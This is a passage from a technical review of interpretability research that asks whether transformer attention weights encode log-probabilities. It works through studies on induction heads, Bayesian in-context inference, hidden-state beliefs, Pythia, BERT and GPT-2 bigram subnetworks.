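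A divergence of 1 is far from a close match. The average weights rare and common characters equally, so the table could be much better for the common ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the late rise occurs because the feed-forward layer also starts to use the induction head's output, an interaction their hand-made solution leaves out.

The sizes of the entries in the second head's key matrix don't look like log-probabilities either. They are smaller for capital letters, which appear less often as triggers. In this task only an exact match is correct, so the ideal scores for matches and non-matches are infinitely far apart. The learned sizes probably reflect how often training strengthened each pair.

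In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) analyse a similar hand-made model and conclude that its stored bigram knowledge can only suppress tokens, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This conclusion depends on a constant that doesn't affect the softmax's output. They also point out a real problem with scale. The head in this model adds at most 1 to the logit of a copied token, but the log-probabilities of two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 differ by 4.6. The head can't make the rarer token more likely than the more common one unless its output matrix is several times larger.

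### Counting within the context

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) gave every training sequence its own randomly drawn transition probabilities between two or three tokens. The weights therefore cannot store the right probabilities, and the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. If token 2 has been followed three times by token 1, twice by token 2 and once by token 3, the Bayesian estimate adds one to each count and gives 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

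Two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers came close to the Bayesian optimum. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Copying those tokens makes each token's logit proportional to how often it had followed the current token.

These logits are proportional to probabilities, whereas the loss calls for their logarithms. Edelman and colleagues mention this in a footnote and report that a linear rescaling gets close to the best possible loss. With only two tokens, it is easy to see why. Suppose the head multiplies each frequency by 2.5 and uses the results as logits:

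| True probability of token 1 | Prediction | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.051 |

Only the extreme case causes a large error, and it is rare when the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly. So a model can closely match the Bayesian answer without computing a logarithm in its heads. As calculated earlier, one multiplier no longer works for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

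D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied sequences of five possible tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. Exact repeats of a two-token context are often too rare to give reliable counts. The researchers constructed a two-layer transformer that also learns from partial matches. For each earlier position $s$, let $m_s$ be the number of preceding tokens (0, 1 or 2) that match the current context. The predicted probability of $y$ is

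$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/N + \sum_{s:\,x_s = y} e^{\beta m_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s e^{\beta m_s}} ,$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$, $N$ is the vocabulary size, $\beta$ is the score for each matching token and $\kappa$ is the score of a marker at the start of the sequence. Without a marker, the terms in $e^\kappa$ disappear.

Suppose there is no marker, one exact match followed by A, four half matches followed by B, and 20 non-matching positions followed by other tokens.

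| Score per matching token | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With a high $\beta$, the head counts only exact matches, and its prediction becomes nearly certain after a single observation. With a lower $\beta$, it blends statistics from longer and shorter contexts, as Jelinek-Mercer smoothing did in older language models.

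The start marker, which acts as an attention sink, gives the head a second way to smooth its estimates. If $\beta$ is high and the marker's score exceeds that of an exact match by $\log 5$, or 1.61, the marker has the weight of five imaginary observations, one for each token. After one exact match, the marker takes 5/6 of the attention, and the head predicts the token that followed with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. This is exactly the Bayesian answer under a uniform prior over the transition probabilities. In general, the marker's score minus that of an exact match is the logarithm of the number of imaginary observations.

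Trained models, including a standard transformer with normalisation and a feed-forward layer, behaved much like the construction. Their predictions approached the Bayesian optimum, and their attention had the predicted mixture of full matches, partial matches and the marker. In a variant where contexts with the same last token have similar transition probabilities, D'Angelo and colleagues trained only two numbers in the construction, the score for matching the latest token and the score for matching the older one. The construction then performed as well as the fully trained models.

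They also inspected the weights of a trained model that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the stream. Its second-layer query-key matrix had the predicted structure, a multiple of the identity for each of the two context tokens. The multiple was larger for the latest token, which is more informative in that variant.

An identity matrix contains no information about which tokens follow which. The training data has no lasting pattern of this kind to learn, because every sequence has new transition probabilities, and over the whole training set each token follows every other about equally often. The weights can therefore match corpus statistics only if some probabilities stay the same throughout training.

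### Query-key weights that hold log-probabilities

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed probability table with a hidden structure that changes from prompt to prompt. Each prompt contains several examples of equal length. Within an example, the token at each position depends on the token at one earlier position, called its parent. Position 5 might depend on position 2, and position 6 on position 1. The parents are the same in all the examples of a prompt but differ between prompts. The probability $\pi(y \mid a)$ of a token $y$ given a parent token $a$ is the same throughout the dataset. The model has to infer the parents from the completed examples and then predict the tokens of the last one.

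If all earlier positions are equally likely to be the parent at first, the posterior probability that position $j$ is the parent of position $h$ after $L$ examples is

$$P(j \mid \text{examples}) \propto \exp \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi\big(x^{(l)}_h \mid x^{(l)}_j\big) ,$$

where $x^{(l)}_h$ is the token at position $h$ of example $l$. Suppose there are two tokens, and each token repeats its parent with probability 0.8. In three examples, position 5 agrees with position 2 every time and with position 3 only once. The sums of logarithms are −0.67 and −3.44, so position 2 is 16 times as likely to be the parent. If these are the only candidates, its posterior probability is 0.94.

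A two-layer transformer can do this calculation exactly. The first layer collects the tokens at each position in the earlier examples. The second layer's query-key table holds $\log \pi$, its scores are the sums above, and the softmax turns them into the posterior. This table is a case of the earlier query-key formula $\log R(a \mid b) - \log P(a)$, which equals $\log \pi(b \mid a) - \log P(b)$ by Bayes' rule. The last term is the same for all candidate parents, so it doesn't affect the softmax.

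Wei and colleagues trained a simplified version of such a model. Its first-layer heads compute attention scores from relative position alone, its second layer has a single head, and each layer's output is stored separately. With five tokens and ten examples per prompt, seven of the ten first-layer heads learned to copy from the right positions, and the corresponding blocks of the second layer's query-key matrix resembled each other. After a softmax over the next tokens, the output-value table reproduced $\pi$ with a squared error of 0.001, so it held $\log \pi$ up to a constant for each attended token.

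The same head can therefore have attention weights close to a posterior and an output-value table of log-probabilities. With ten examples, the evidence mostly singles out one parent, so it hardly matters that the head averages logits instead of mixing probabilities.

A direct test of the query-key table used 20 tokens and three examples, and trained the table with the output-value weights fixed. The choice of constants added to the scores turned out to be crucial. Suppose parent A produces tokens A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, parent B produces them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the scores are the logs of these probabilities. Adding 2 to both scores for query B doesn't change the attention, because both candidate parents gain equally. But applying a softmax to parent A's scores over the tokens it could produce now gives 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The right comparison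 applies the softmax over the possible parents of one query token at a time.

Compared in this way, the trained table and $\log \pi$ nearly matched. The absolute differences between the two softmaxed tables, summed and divided by 20, came to 0.028 out of a maximum of 2. With the softmax in the wrong direction, the error was 0.350.

This is the best evidence so far that training can make a head's query-key weights encode log-probabilities. The comparison is stricter than a correlation because it doesn't fit a scale, so a table with the right pattern but half the right size would fail. The result supports a match for likely pairs, but the comparison barely tests unlikely ones. If the correct softmaxed value is 0.001 and the trained table gives 0.00005, the logarithms differ by 3, but the difference between the values adds less than 0.001 to the sum before the division by 20.

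The design also makes the match easier to find, because tokens have separate coordinates, with no embedding to undo, and the researchers restricted the query-key matrix to the form their derivation requires. More standard transformers, some with feed-forward layers, learned the same attention patterns and identified parents about as well as the exact Bayesian calculation. The result about attention therefore extends to these models, but their weights may not contain a similar table.

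Models trained with fewer examples per prompt were closer to the Bayesian answer when the number of examples changed. A likely reason is that the exact logarithms matter most when there are few examples, because many examples make the correct parent obvious, and then any table that favours it by a wide margin gives a low loss.

In a second task, Wei and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous vectors, each a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus noise. The exact log-likelihood of a candidate parent includes a penalty on the length of its vector. An ordinary attention score has no such term, and Chedid found the same gap for keys of different lengths. The trained model chose parents noticeably less well than the Bayesian method when there were few examples, but nearly matched it with 20 examples.

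### Beliefs about a hidden state

In a hidden Markov model, each token depends on a hidden state that changes over time. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and these probabilities are called its beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues found that a linear map can recover these beliefs from the activations of trained transformers (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, 2024). Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues asked how an attention head helps compute the beliefs (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

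They used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the state changes to each of the other two with probability $x$. It then emits its own token with probability $\alpha$, or one of the other two with equal probability. An exact update of the belief has to go through the text one token at a time, whereas a head reads all positions at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore derived the best estimate that treats each token as a separate correction:

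$$\hat P_i(S) = P(S) + \sum_{j \le i} (1 - 3x)^{\,i-j}\,\big[P(S \mid a_j) - P(S)\big] ,$$

where $a_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $P(S \mid a_j)$ is the belief about the state at that position from this token alone. The factor $1 - 3x$ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix and measures how much information about the state survives each step.

In a one-layer transformer trained with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attention weights were multiplied by about 0.55 for each step back, as predicted, and barely depended on the tokens. They reflect how quickly old evidence goes out of date rather than a posterior over relevant positions, which would change with the tokens there.

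After multiplication by the output matrix, the head's value vectors pointed in three directions, one for each token. These directions matched the brackets in the formula. The more attention a position got, the shorter its vectors were. The first position got unusually high attention from the position after it, and its vectors were short. This is a measured example of the trade-off derived earlier between attention weights and output-value entries.

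The formula contains differences of probabilities, not of logarithms, but the two versions are hard to distinguish in this experiment. A token changes the state probabilities from one third each to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a difference of (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). The centred logarithms of the new probabilities are (0.73, −0.37, −0.37), which point in the same direction because the two other states are interchangeable. With each position further back, the logarithmic version shrinks by a factor of about 0.56 and the probability version by 0.55. More informative tokens could make the versions distinguishable, since with $\alpha = 0.9$ the logarithmic factor would be 0.45.

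More informative tokens are also where the formula works less well. Piotrowski and colleagues report a close match for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and growing deviations outside that range. Adding up separate corrections exaggerates repeated evidence, as a calculation for $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ shows:

| Times the same token has occurred in a row | Sum of corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
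| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the sum after five identical tokens would be 1.32, which can't be a probability. In the trained models, the feed-forward layer after the head turns the approximate beliefs into nearly exact ones, so the head's output is only an intermediate result.

If $x$ is greater than one third, the eigenvalue is negative, and a token's influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a model with one head made worse predictions. A model with two heads solved the problem with opposite value vectors, with one head attending at even distances and the other at odd ones. As in the two-head skip-trigram model, the two output-value tables would largely cancel if added.

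### Accurate predictions from different weights

Agarwal and colleagues use the name "Bayesian wind tunnels" for the tasks on which their small transformers came so close to the ideal entropy. In one of them, the prompt reveals part of a random one-to-one mapping, and the model has to predict the partner of a new item. If 17 of 20 partners have already appeared, the remaining three are equally likely, and the ideal prediction has entropy $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Matching this entropy doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a model that divided its probability evenly among three wrong partners would match it too. Even if every probability matched, that would describe only the model's outputs.

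Researchers have identified other algorithms in small transformers that a model can also run on its input without storing a table of log-probabilities. D'Angelo and colleagues cite one that uses mirror descent, an optimisation method, to infer a latent mixture, in which several hidden sources generate the data.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced brackets of several types. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that models can solve this task with very different weights, and that one layer's attention pattern can be almost random without affecting the predictions. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training also led to widely different solutions.

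For example, after "( [ ]", the model needs to represent that the round bracket is still open. Suppose a first layer has computed the type and depth of each bracket. A second-layer head then adds a vector for the opening square bracket and subtracts the same vector for the closing one. If the head attends equally to both, the two contributions cancel.

| | Attention on "(" | Attention on "[" | Attention on "]" | What remains |
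|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 times the vector for "(" |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 times the vector for "(" |

Head A appears to attend to the open bracket, while head B appears not to. Both heads output vectors in the same direction, and normalisation removes the difference in length. Neither attention pattern is a posterior over the relevant position, and the scores can take many values as long as matching brackets get equal attention. Identifying the algorithm requires examining the two layers together.

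Extra heads create a similar ambiguity in the bigram task. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, one first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the copying.

### Plateaus and sudden changes during training

A table's contents also depend on the stage of training. Edelman and colleagues' models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the sequence, and finally used the frequencies of pairs. The loss stayed nearly constant for a long time at the single-token stage before dropping suddenly. When each token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages, with a plateau in the loss for each shorter context.

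The simpler solution seems to delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on transition probabilities that made single-token frequencies useless, the models learned the pair statistics much faster and skipped most of the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data. In a simplified version of the model, the single-token solution has equal second-layer scores for all pairs of tokens. A reader could therefore easily and correctly work out from the weights what a model on the plateau does at that point, but those weights would be a poor guide to the finished model.

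The weights can also change well before the behaviour does. Bietti and colleagues generated new sequences for every training step, so a longer run also meant more data. In the models that learned both kinds of knowledge, the copying table in the second head's output matrix improved early but had only a small effect on accuracy. Accuracy on the repeated outputs rose later, once the key matrices had learned where to attend. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps of a separate run, the key matrices learned nothing during those steps. Snell and colleagues, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy, found the same order in other models.

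Wei and colleagues' analysis of the first training step shows that the scores don't start out as logarithms. If attention is uniform at first, the push on the score of candidate parent $j$ is proportional to the average of

$$\frac{\pi(x_h \mid x_j)}{P(x_h)} - 1 .$$

This average is largest for the true parent, so training moves in the right direction from the start. But the expression is a probability ratio minus one, and the finished table contains the logarithm of that ratio. For a pair that is five times as likely as chance, the ratio minus one is 4 and the logarithm is 1.6. For a pair that is one fifth as likely as chance, the values are −0.8 and −1.6. Early weights should therefore emphasise strong positive associations and understate negative ones.

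Training can produce temporary patterns that are not part of the solution. In Edelman and colleagues' task, the first layer only needs to attend one token back, but shortly before the second drop in the loss, its position scores were also higher for three and five tokens back than for two and four. The researchers derived this alternating pattern for the simplified model, traced it to the eigenvalues of the random transition matrices, and then found it in real transformers too.

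## Models trained on natural text

No published study seems to have compared the whole output-value table of a head in a pretrained language model with log-probabilities computed from text counts. Kamoda and colleagues compared query-key scores with counts of preceding tokens, but only by rank, and MAPS tests output-value tables against hand-written word pairs. Im and colleagues come closest to explaining how the statistics of ordinary text get into the weights, but their formulas describe early training and contain probabilities rather than their logarithms.

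### The first steps of training

Im and colleagues analyse a transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Its residual stream has a separate coordinate for each of the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, so it needs no embedding matrix. Each layer has a query-key matrix $W$, a value matrix $V$ and a learned score for each relative distance. After the last layer, a matrix $U$ turns the residual stream into logits. The direct path is therefore $U$, and a head's output-value table is $VU$, whose rows correspond to attended tokens.

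All the weights start at or very near zero, so at first the model gives every token a probability of $1/N$. The first step of gradient descent changes only $U$. Wherever $b$ is the current token, the gradient raises the logit of the token that actually follows and lowers every logit by a small equal amount. With learning rate $\eta$, the result is $U = \eta B$, where $B$ is the bigram map:

$$B_{by} = P(b)\left[P(y \mid b) - \frac{1}{N}\right].$$

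The value matrix gets no gradient in this step, because nothing a head writes can reach the logits while $U$ is zero. In the second step it does get one, and that gradient contains $U$ as a factor. Attention is still uniform, so the head reads an average of all the tokens so far. This gives $V = \eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$, where $\Phi$ is the context map:

$$\Phi_{ya} = P_{\text{ctx}}(a)\left[P_{\text{ctx}}(y \mid a) - \frac{1}{N}\right].$$

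In the probabilities marked "ctx", $y$ is the token at a random position in the text, and $a$ is a random token from anywhere before it in the same passage. The context map has the same form as the bigram map but counts tokens at any distance.

Multiplying $V$ by $U$ gives the output-value table. Up to a constant factor, it is $\Phi^\top \Sigma$, where $\Sigma = B^\top B$ is the interchangeability map:

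$$\Sigma_{my} = \sum_b B_{bm} B_{by} .$$

An entry of $\Sigma$ is large when $m$ and $y$ are both common and tend to follow the same tokens, as "car" and "truck" both follow "red". The head therefore promotes words that are interchangeable with the words that usually come after $a$. Here is a made-up example for the attended token "pond":

| Next token | Context map for "pond" | Interchangeability with "fish" | Output-value entry |
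|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| frog | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| spoon | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The head raises "frog" almost as much as "fish", although "pond" and "frog" have no special association in the counts. A table of pointwise mutual information would give "frog" and "spoon" about the same score.

The query-key matrix starts to change only in the third step, because its gradient contains both $U$ and $V$. Write $G = \Phi^\top \Sigma$. At a place in the text with current token $b$, next token $y$ and $t$ positions to attend to, the gradient raises the score of an earlier token $a$ by an amount proportional to

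$$\frac{1}{t}\left(G_{ay} - \bar G\right),$$

where $\bar G$ is the average of $G_{a'y}$ over the tokens $a'$ at those $t$ positions. This is the exact gradient that Oursland states, with uniform attention put in. Summed over the text, the entry for $b$ and $a$ measures how much more than its competitors $a$ helps to predict whatever follows $b$. It depends on three tokens, so one can't compute it by counting how often $a$ and $b$ occur together.

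After $s$ steps, the multipliers on the three formulas are about $s\eta$ for $U$, $(s\eta)^2/2$ for $V$ and $(s\eta)^4/8$ for $W$. With a learning rate of 0.005, the exact values after 10 steps are 0.05, 0.0011 and 0.0000005. The direct path therefore learns first, the output-value table second and the query-key table last, the same order Snell and colleagues found in other networks. The formulas are the same for every layer.

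### Probabilities and their baseline

The bigram map and a log-probability table come from the same counts but can look very different. Suppose the vocabulary has 3,000 words.

| First token's share of the text | Probability of the second token after it | Bigram map (millionths) | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 997 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 7 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10 | −2.3 |

In the bigram map, a likely successor of a rare word has a value similar to that of an unlikely successor of a common word. This is due to the factor $P(b)$, which arises because a common token gets more updates than a rare one in a fixed number of steps. With enough training, the direct path could learn rare tokens as well as common ones, and at the minimum of the loss the log-probabilities of a token's successors don't depend on how common the token itself is.

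The baseline also differs, because both maps subtract $1/N$, whereas pointwise mutual information compares each next token with its own overall frequency. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text but only 1% of the tokens after "red". Its pointwise mutual information with "red" is −1.6, but its entry in the bigram map is positive because 1% is far more than $1/N$, which is one in 3,000. At this stage, every common word has a positive entry after nearly every token.

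A close match with these formulas is therefore evidence that the weights do not hold log-probabilities at that point in training, but it does not show what the weights hold once training is finished.

### The match on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by language models. They kept the 3,000 most common words and 65,536 passages of 201 words each. With a learning rate of 0.005, they measured the cosine similarity between the trained matrices and the formulas throughout training, and then repeated the test with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces. These are the lowest values at any point:

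| Weights | Words, 100 passes through the data | Word pieces, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key matrices | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Value matrices | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Output matrix $U$ | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |

The evidence for the formulas comes from these measured similarities, which are much higher than the theorem guarantees. At these settings, the theorem covers only the first five steps, while 100 passes take 3,200 steps. Its error bound for the query-key matrices is also larger than the predicted matrices, so even matrices of zeros would satisfy it.

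But a model can match them this well only while it has learned very little. For example, if one word makes up 5% of the text and a second word follows it 10% of the time, then according to the formula, 3,200 steps at this learning rate raise the second word's logit by only 0.08.

Training with a learning rate ten times higher gives a better idea of what happens later. After 30 passes through the data, all the matrices still had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the formulas, and after 100 passes they were all above 0.7. Meanwhile, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which is still equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210 words. The similarity should fall if the weights are moving from centred probabilities towards logarithms, but it would also fall if they were moving towards something else. Im and colleagues did not compare the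 weights with logarithms, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

They also removed from each matrix the component that lies along its formula, one matrix at a time, and measured the loss:

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output matrix $U$ | 8.287 |

The model did worse than uniform guessing without its bigram component. The query-key matrices matched their formula closely for much of training, but the matching part had almost no effect on the predictions, so the formula explains very little of the model's behaviour at this stage.

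To see whether the maps capture meaning, Im and colleagues listed the 30 strongest associations of some words and picked out examples. The bigram map links "red" with "ball", "truck" and "balloon". The interchangeability map links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared", which are opposites or closely related words that fit the same sentences. The context map links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat". The lists also contain common words such as "big", which is expected because the maps favour frequent tokens.

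### Pythia-1.4B

A full-size model has many heads per layer, feed-forward layers and a residual stream far narrower than its vocabulary, so its matrices can't be matched entry by entry to those in the theory. Im and colleagues instead built a token-by-token table for each layer of Pythia-1.4B, which has published checkpoints from throughout training. They passed each token through the model on its own and recorded the residual stream at the layer's input. Then they averaged the query-key products of the layer's heads and multiplied the average by the recorded vectors on both sides. They compared the covariance matrix of this table with that of the predicted query-key table, which they computed from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText.

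Early in training, the similarity was very high in every layer except the first. It declined as training continued, starting in the earlier layers. Im and colleagues describe the change as a gradual drift from fixed associations towards richer knowledge.

Averages can hide differences between heads, so the researchers also examined single heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. Heads in layer 2 took the longest to resemble the prediction. Heads in layer 13 were the first to diverge from one another, which suggests that heads specialise first in the middle of the model.

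Im and colleagues did not test the value matrices directly in this way. Instead, they used each layer's whole output for each token, including the feed-forward layer's contribution. Early in training, this output strongly resembled the prediction in all layers, both on OpenWebText and on FineWeb, another collection of web text. Leaving out the feed-forward layer's contribution made a clear difference only in the first layer. These outputs come from whole layers, so the result doesn't establish what any head's output-value table contains.

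The comparison's use of covariances limits what it can show about log-probabilities, and so does its scaling of the predicted tables. Im and colleagues scaled every row to the same length to allow for differences in architecture, which removes the dependence of a row's size on how common its token is. That dependence is one of the clearest differences between the early formulas and log-probabilities. A high score after this scaling is good evidence that Pythia's early weights reflect which tokens have similar statistics, but it doesn't show whether the weights store those statistics as probabilities or as logarithms.

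### Co-occurrence and attention in BERT

A simpler idea is that heads attend between words that often occur together. Li, Li and Risteski (2023) tested this on BERT in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*. They fitted a topic model to Wikipedia, sorting words into 100 topics based on which words tend to appear in the same articles. Average attention between two different words from the same topic was 1.22 to 1.32 times that between words from different topics, depending on how many words each topic included. In a BERT model with random weights, the ratio was 1.00.

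Topics and co-occurrence are closely related, so Li and colleagues also examined the word pairs that co-occur most often, taking as many pairs as there were within a topic. The table gives the averages for these frequent pairs divided by those for same-topic pairs:

| Number of pairs | Attention ratio | Embedding similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| 435 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| 1,711 | 1.13 | 0.76 |

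From these results they conjecture that simple co-occurrence counts can't fully explain either BERT's attention or its embeddings, but they call the evidence preliminary. It is stronger for the embeddings, which were clearly less similar for the most frequent pairs than for same-topic pairs, perhaps because similarity depends more on whether two words are interchangeable than on whether they appear together. But the most frequent pairs got 12% to 14% more attention, a difference in the direction that co-occurrence would predict.

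Raw counts also favour common words. Li and colleagues didn't test pointwise mutual information, which would select different pairs. They measured attention in the running model and averaged it over many sentences, so their comparison doesn't use the query-key table.

Their experiments with artificial text make a stronger case. Each document in that text mixed words from a few of 10 topics, with 10 words per topic, so words of the same topic co-occurred most often by design. In some training runs the value matrix learned to connect every word with all the words of its topic. In others it connected each word only with itself. Both solutions can encode the topics, but they led to different attention:

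| Value matrix connects a word with | Attention to the same word | Attention to other words of its topic | Attention to words of other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| its whole topic | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 |
| itself only | 0.0918 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |

In the second row, the words that co-occur most often get the least attention. The corpus statistics were the same in both cases, so pair counts alone could not have predicted which pattern a model would learn. The prediction also requires the output-value table. This fits Im and colleagues' formula, in which a query-key score depends on how useful the head's output would be.

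Li and colleagues also trained a four-layer model on Wikipedia and tracked the sizes of its matrices. The value matrices grew first, over roughly 100 steps, while the query and key matrices stayed near zero until afterwards. So the order predicted for simplified models can occur on natural text, but it required particular starting weights and learning rates and is usually not visible with the default settings.

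Their mathematical results, like those of Im and colleagues, contain no logarithms. They assume a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, because under cross-entropy the best logits are often infinite. With squared error, the best outputs are probabilities. The trained models showed similar patterns under both losses, so we can't tell from a visible block of related words in a weight matrix which quantity the entries represent.

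### Where bigram predictions come from

A model with only an embedding and an unembedding has to store bigram log-probabilities in its direct path, but larger models can store them elsewhere. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so apart from layer normalisation, its direct path is symmetric and would have to promote "Barack" after "Obama" as strongly as "Obama" after "Barack".

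Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They left the weights unchanged and trained a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each weight. They trained it to make the masked model reproduce bigram probabilities, with a penalty for keeping weights, and by the end nearly every number in the mask was close to 0 or 1. They did not mask the embeddings, the unembedding or the normalisation parameters.

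To judge the result, they correlated the masked model's surprisal with that of a bigram model. Surprisal is minus the log-probability a model assigns to the actual next token.

| Model | Correlation with bigrams, whole model | Correlation with bigrams, best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

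The match with log-probabilities concerns the subnetwork's outputs, which are log-probabilities in any language model, so it doesn't show that any one table inside the subnetwork has that form. About 10 million weights were enough in every model, regardless of size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings already gave a correlation of 0.959.

The first feed-forward layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. At the end of Pythia 1B's training, feed-forward layers contained 82.1% of the subnetwork, the heads' value and output matrices 11.6%, and the query and key matrices 6.3%. A bigram prediction doesn't use earlier tokens, so query and key weights contribute little to it. Bietti and colleagues put the bigram table in a feed-forward layer when they constructed weights for their small model by hand, and models trained on ordinary text seem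 to do something similar. In these models, a search for bigram log-probabilities only in the direct path and the heads would probably miss most of them.

Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because a mask can choose among a very large number of weights. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high correlations even in randomly initialised models, particularly after inserting trained embeddings and unembeddings. Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence. In trained models, this raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights selected to preserve the model's own predictions. Removing random weights with the same distribution over the layers had almost no effect.

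The two selected sets also overlapped. In Pythia 1B, the set that best preserved the model's own predictions contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance. When Chang and Bergen limited this set to very few weights, its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the original model's. Bigram prediction is apparently the most useful thing a model can do with so little capacity.

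Bigrams also appear early in training. Chang and Bergen cite several studies in which language models came to resemble bigram statistics first and those of longer sequences later. In another study they cite, rules based on such sequences reproduced a model's predictions to some degree. In Pythia 1B, the whole model's resemblance to bigrams peaked early, while that of the best small subnetworks peaked over 2,000 steps later, at around step 4,000. At that point a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. The bigram information was still there but took more weights to extract, possibly because the model had adapted some of those weights for finer predictions. The same could happen to the associations that Im and colleagues measured, so a model may retain the information even when a table becomes less similar to its early formula.

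### Context heads in GPT-2

The six first-layer heads of GPT-2 small with wide positional kernels allow a more detailed reading of weights trained on ordinary text. Because their softmax denominators are nearly constant for a given current token and position, each head's output is close to a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per token. Their kernels are also similar enough to treat as one, which makes it possible to add the six vectors for each token $a$:

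$$v(a) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(a)}{Z_h}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, e_a .$$

Here $f_h(a)$ is the head's content factor for $a$, $Z_h$ is its typical denominator measured on a short sample of text, and $e_a$ is the token's embedding after normalisation. Together, the six heads write approximately $\sum_j \pi_j\, v(a_j)$, a decaying average that depends little on the exact order of the tokens.

A neuron in the first feed-forward layer takes the dot product of its input weights $w$ with the stream. Each token in the window adds $\pi_j\, w^\top v(a_j)$ to the neuron's input, so listing $w^\top v(a)$ for the whole vocabulary shows which kinds of text activate the neuron. One neuron separates British from American text. Another gives high values to 1917, 1918, 1942, 1943 and 1944, and also to "Sherman", which suggests that it responds to war more generally.

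The researcher who sorted these heads by kernel checked the approximation against the running model, using texts with and without the relevant kind of content. For a neuron that responds to religious text, the predicted input tracked the real one with errors of about ±0.5. The prediction was usually right about whether the neuron would activate, but too noisy to replace its exact value. Much of the error probably came from calculating every $v(a)$ as if the current token were "the".

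These neurons would be a good place to look for log-probabilities of another kind. A naive Bayes classifier that separates British from American text gives each word $a$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid \text{British})}{P(a \mid \text{American})}$$

and adds up the scores. A head normally averages its evidence instead of adding it, but over a window of constant width the two differ only by a constant factor. So $w^\top v(a)$ could be proportional to this logarithm, and one could test that by counting words in British and American texts. So far the evidence is only that the words at the top and bottom of the lists make sense. The numbers come from the output-value products of six heads and the weights of a neuron, without the unembedding matrix, so the heads' own output-value tables could look meaningless even if the match were exact.

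## Heads in later layers

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes a text about a trip to Zambia, one of its middle-layer heads attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A table of token pairs would not predict this, because "Ivory" and "a" have no special connection. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia to the residual stream at "a". The later head responds to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other African countries was 0.27.

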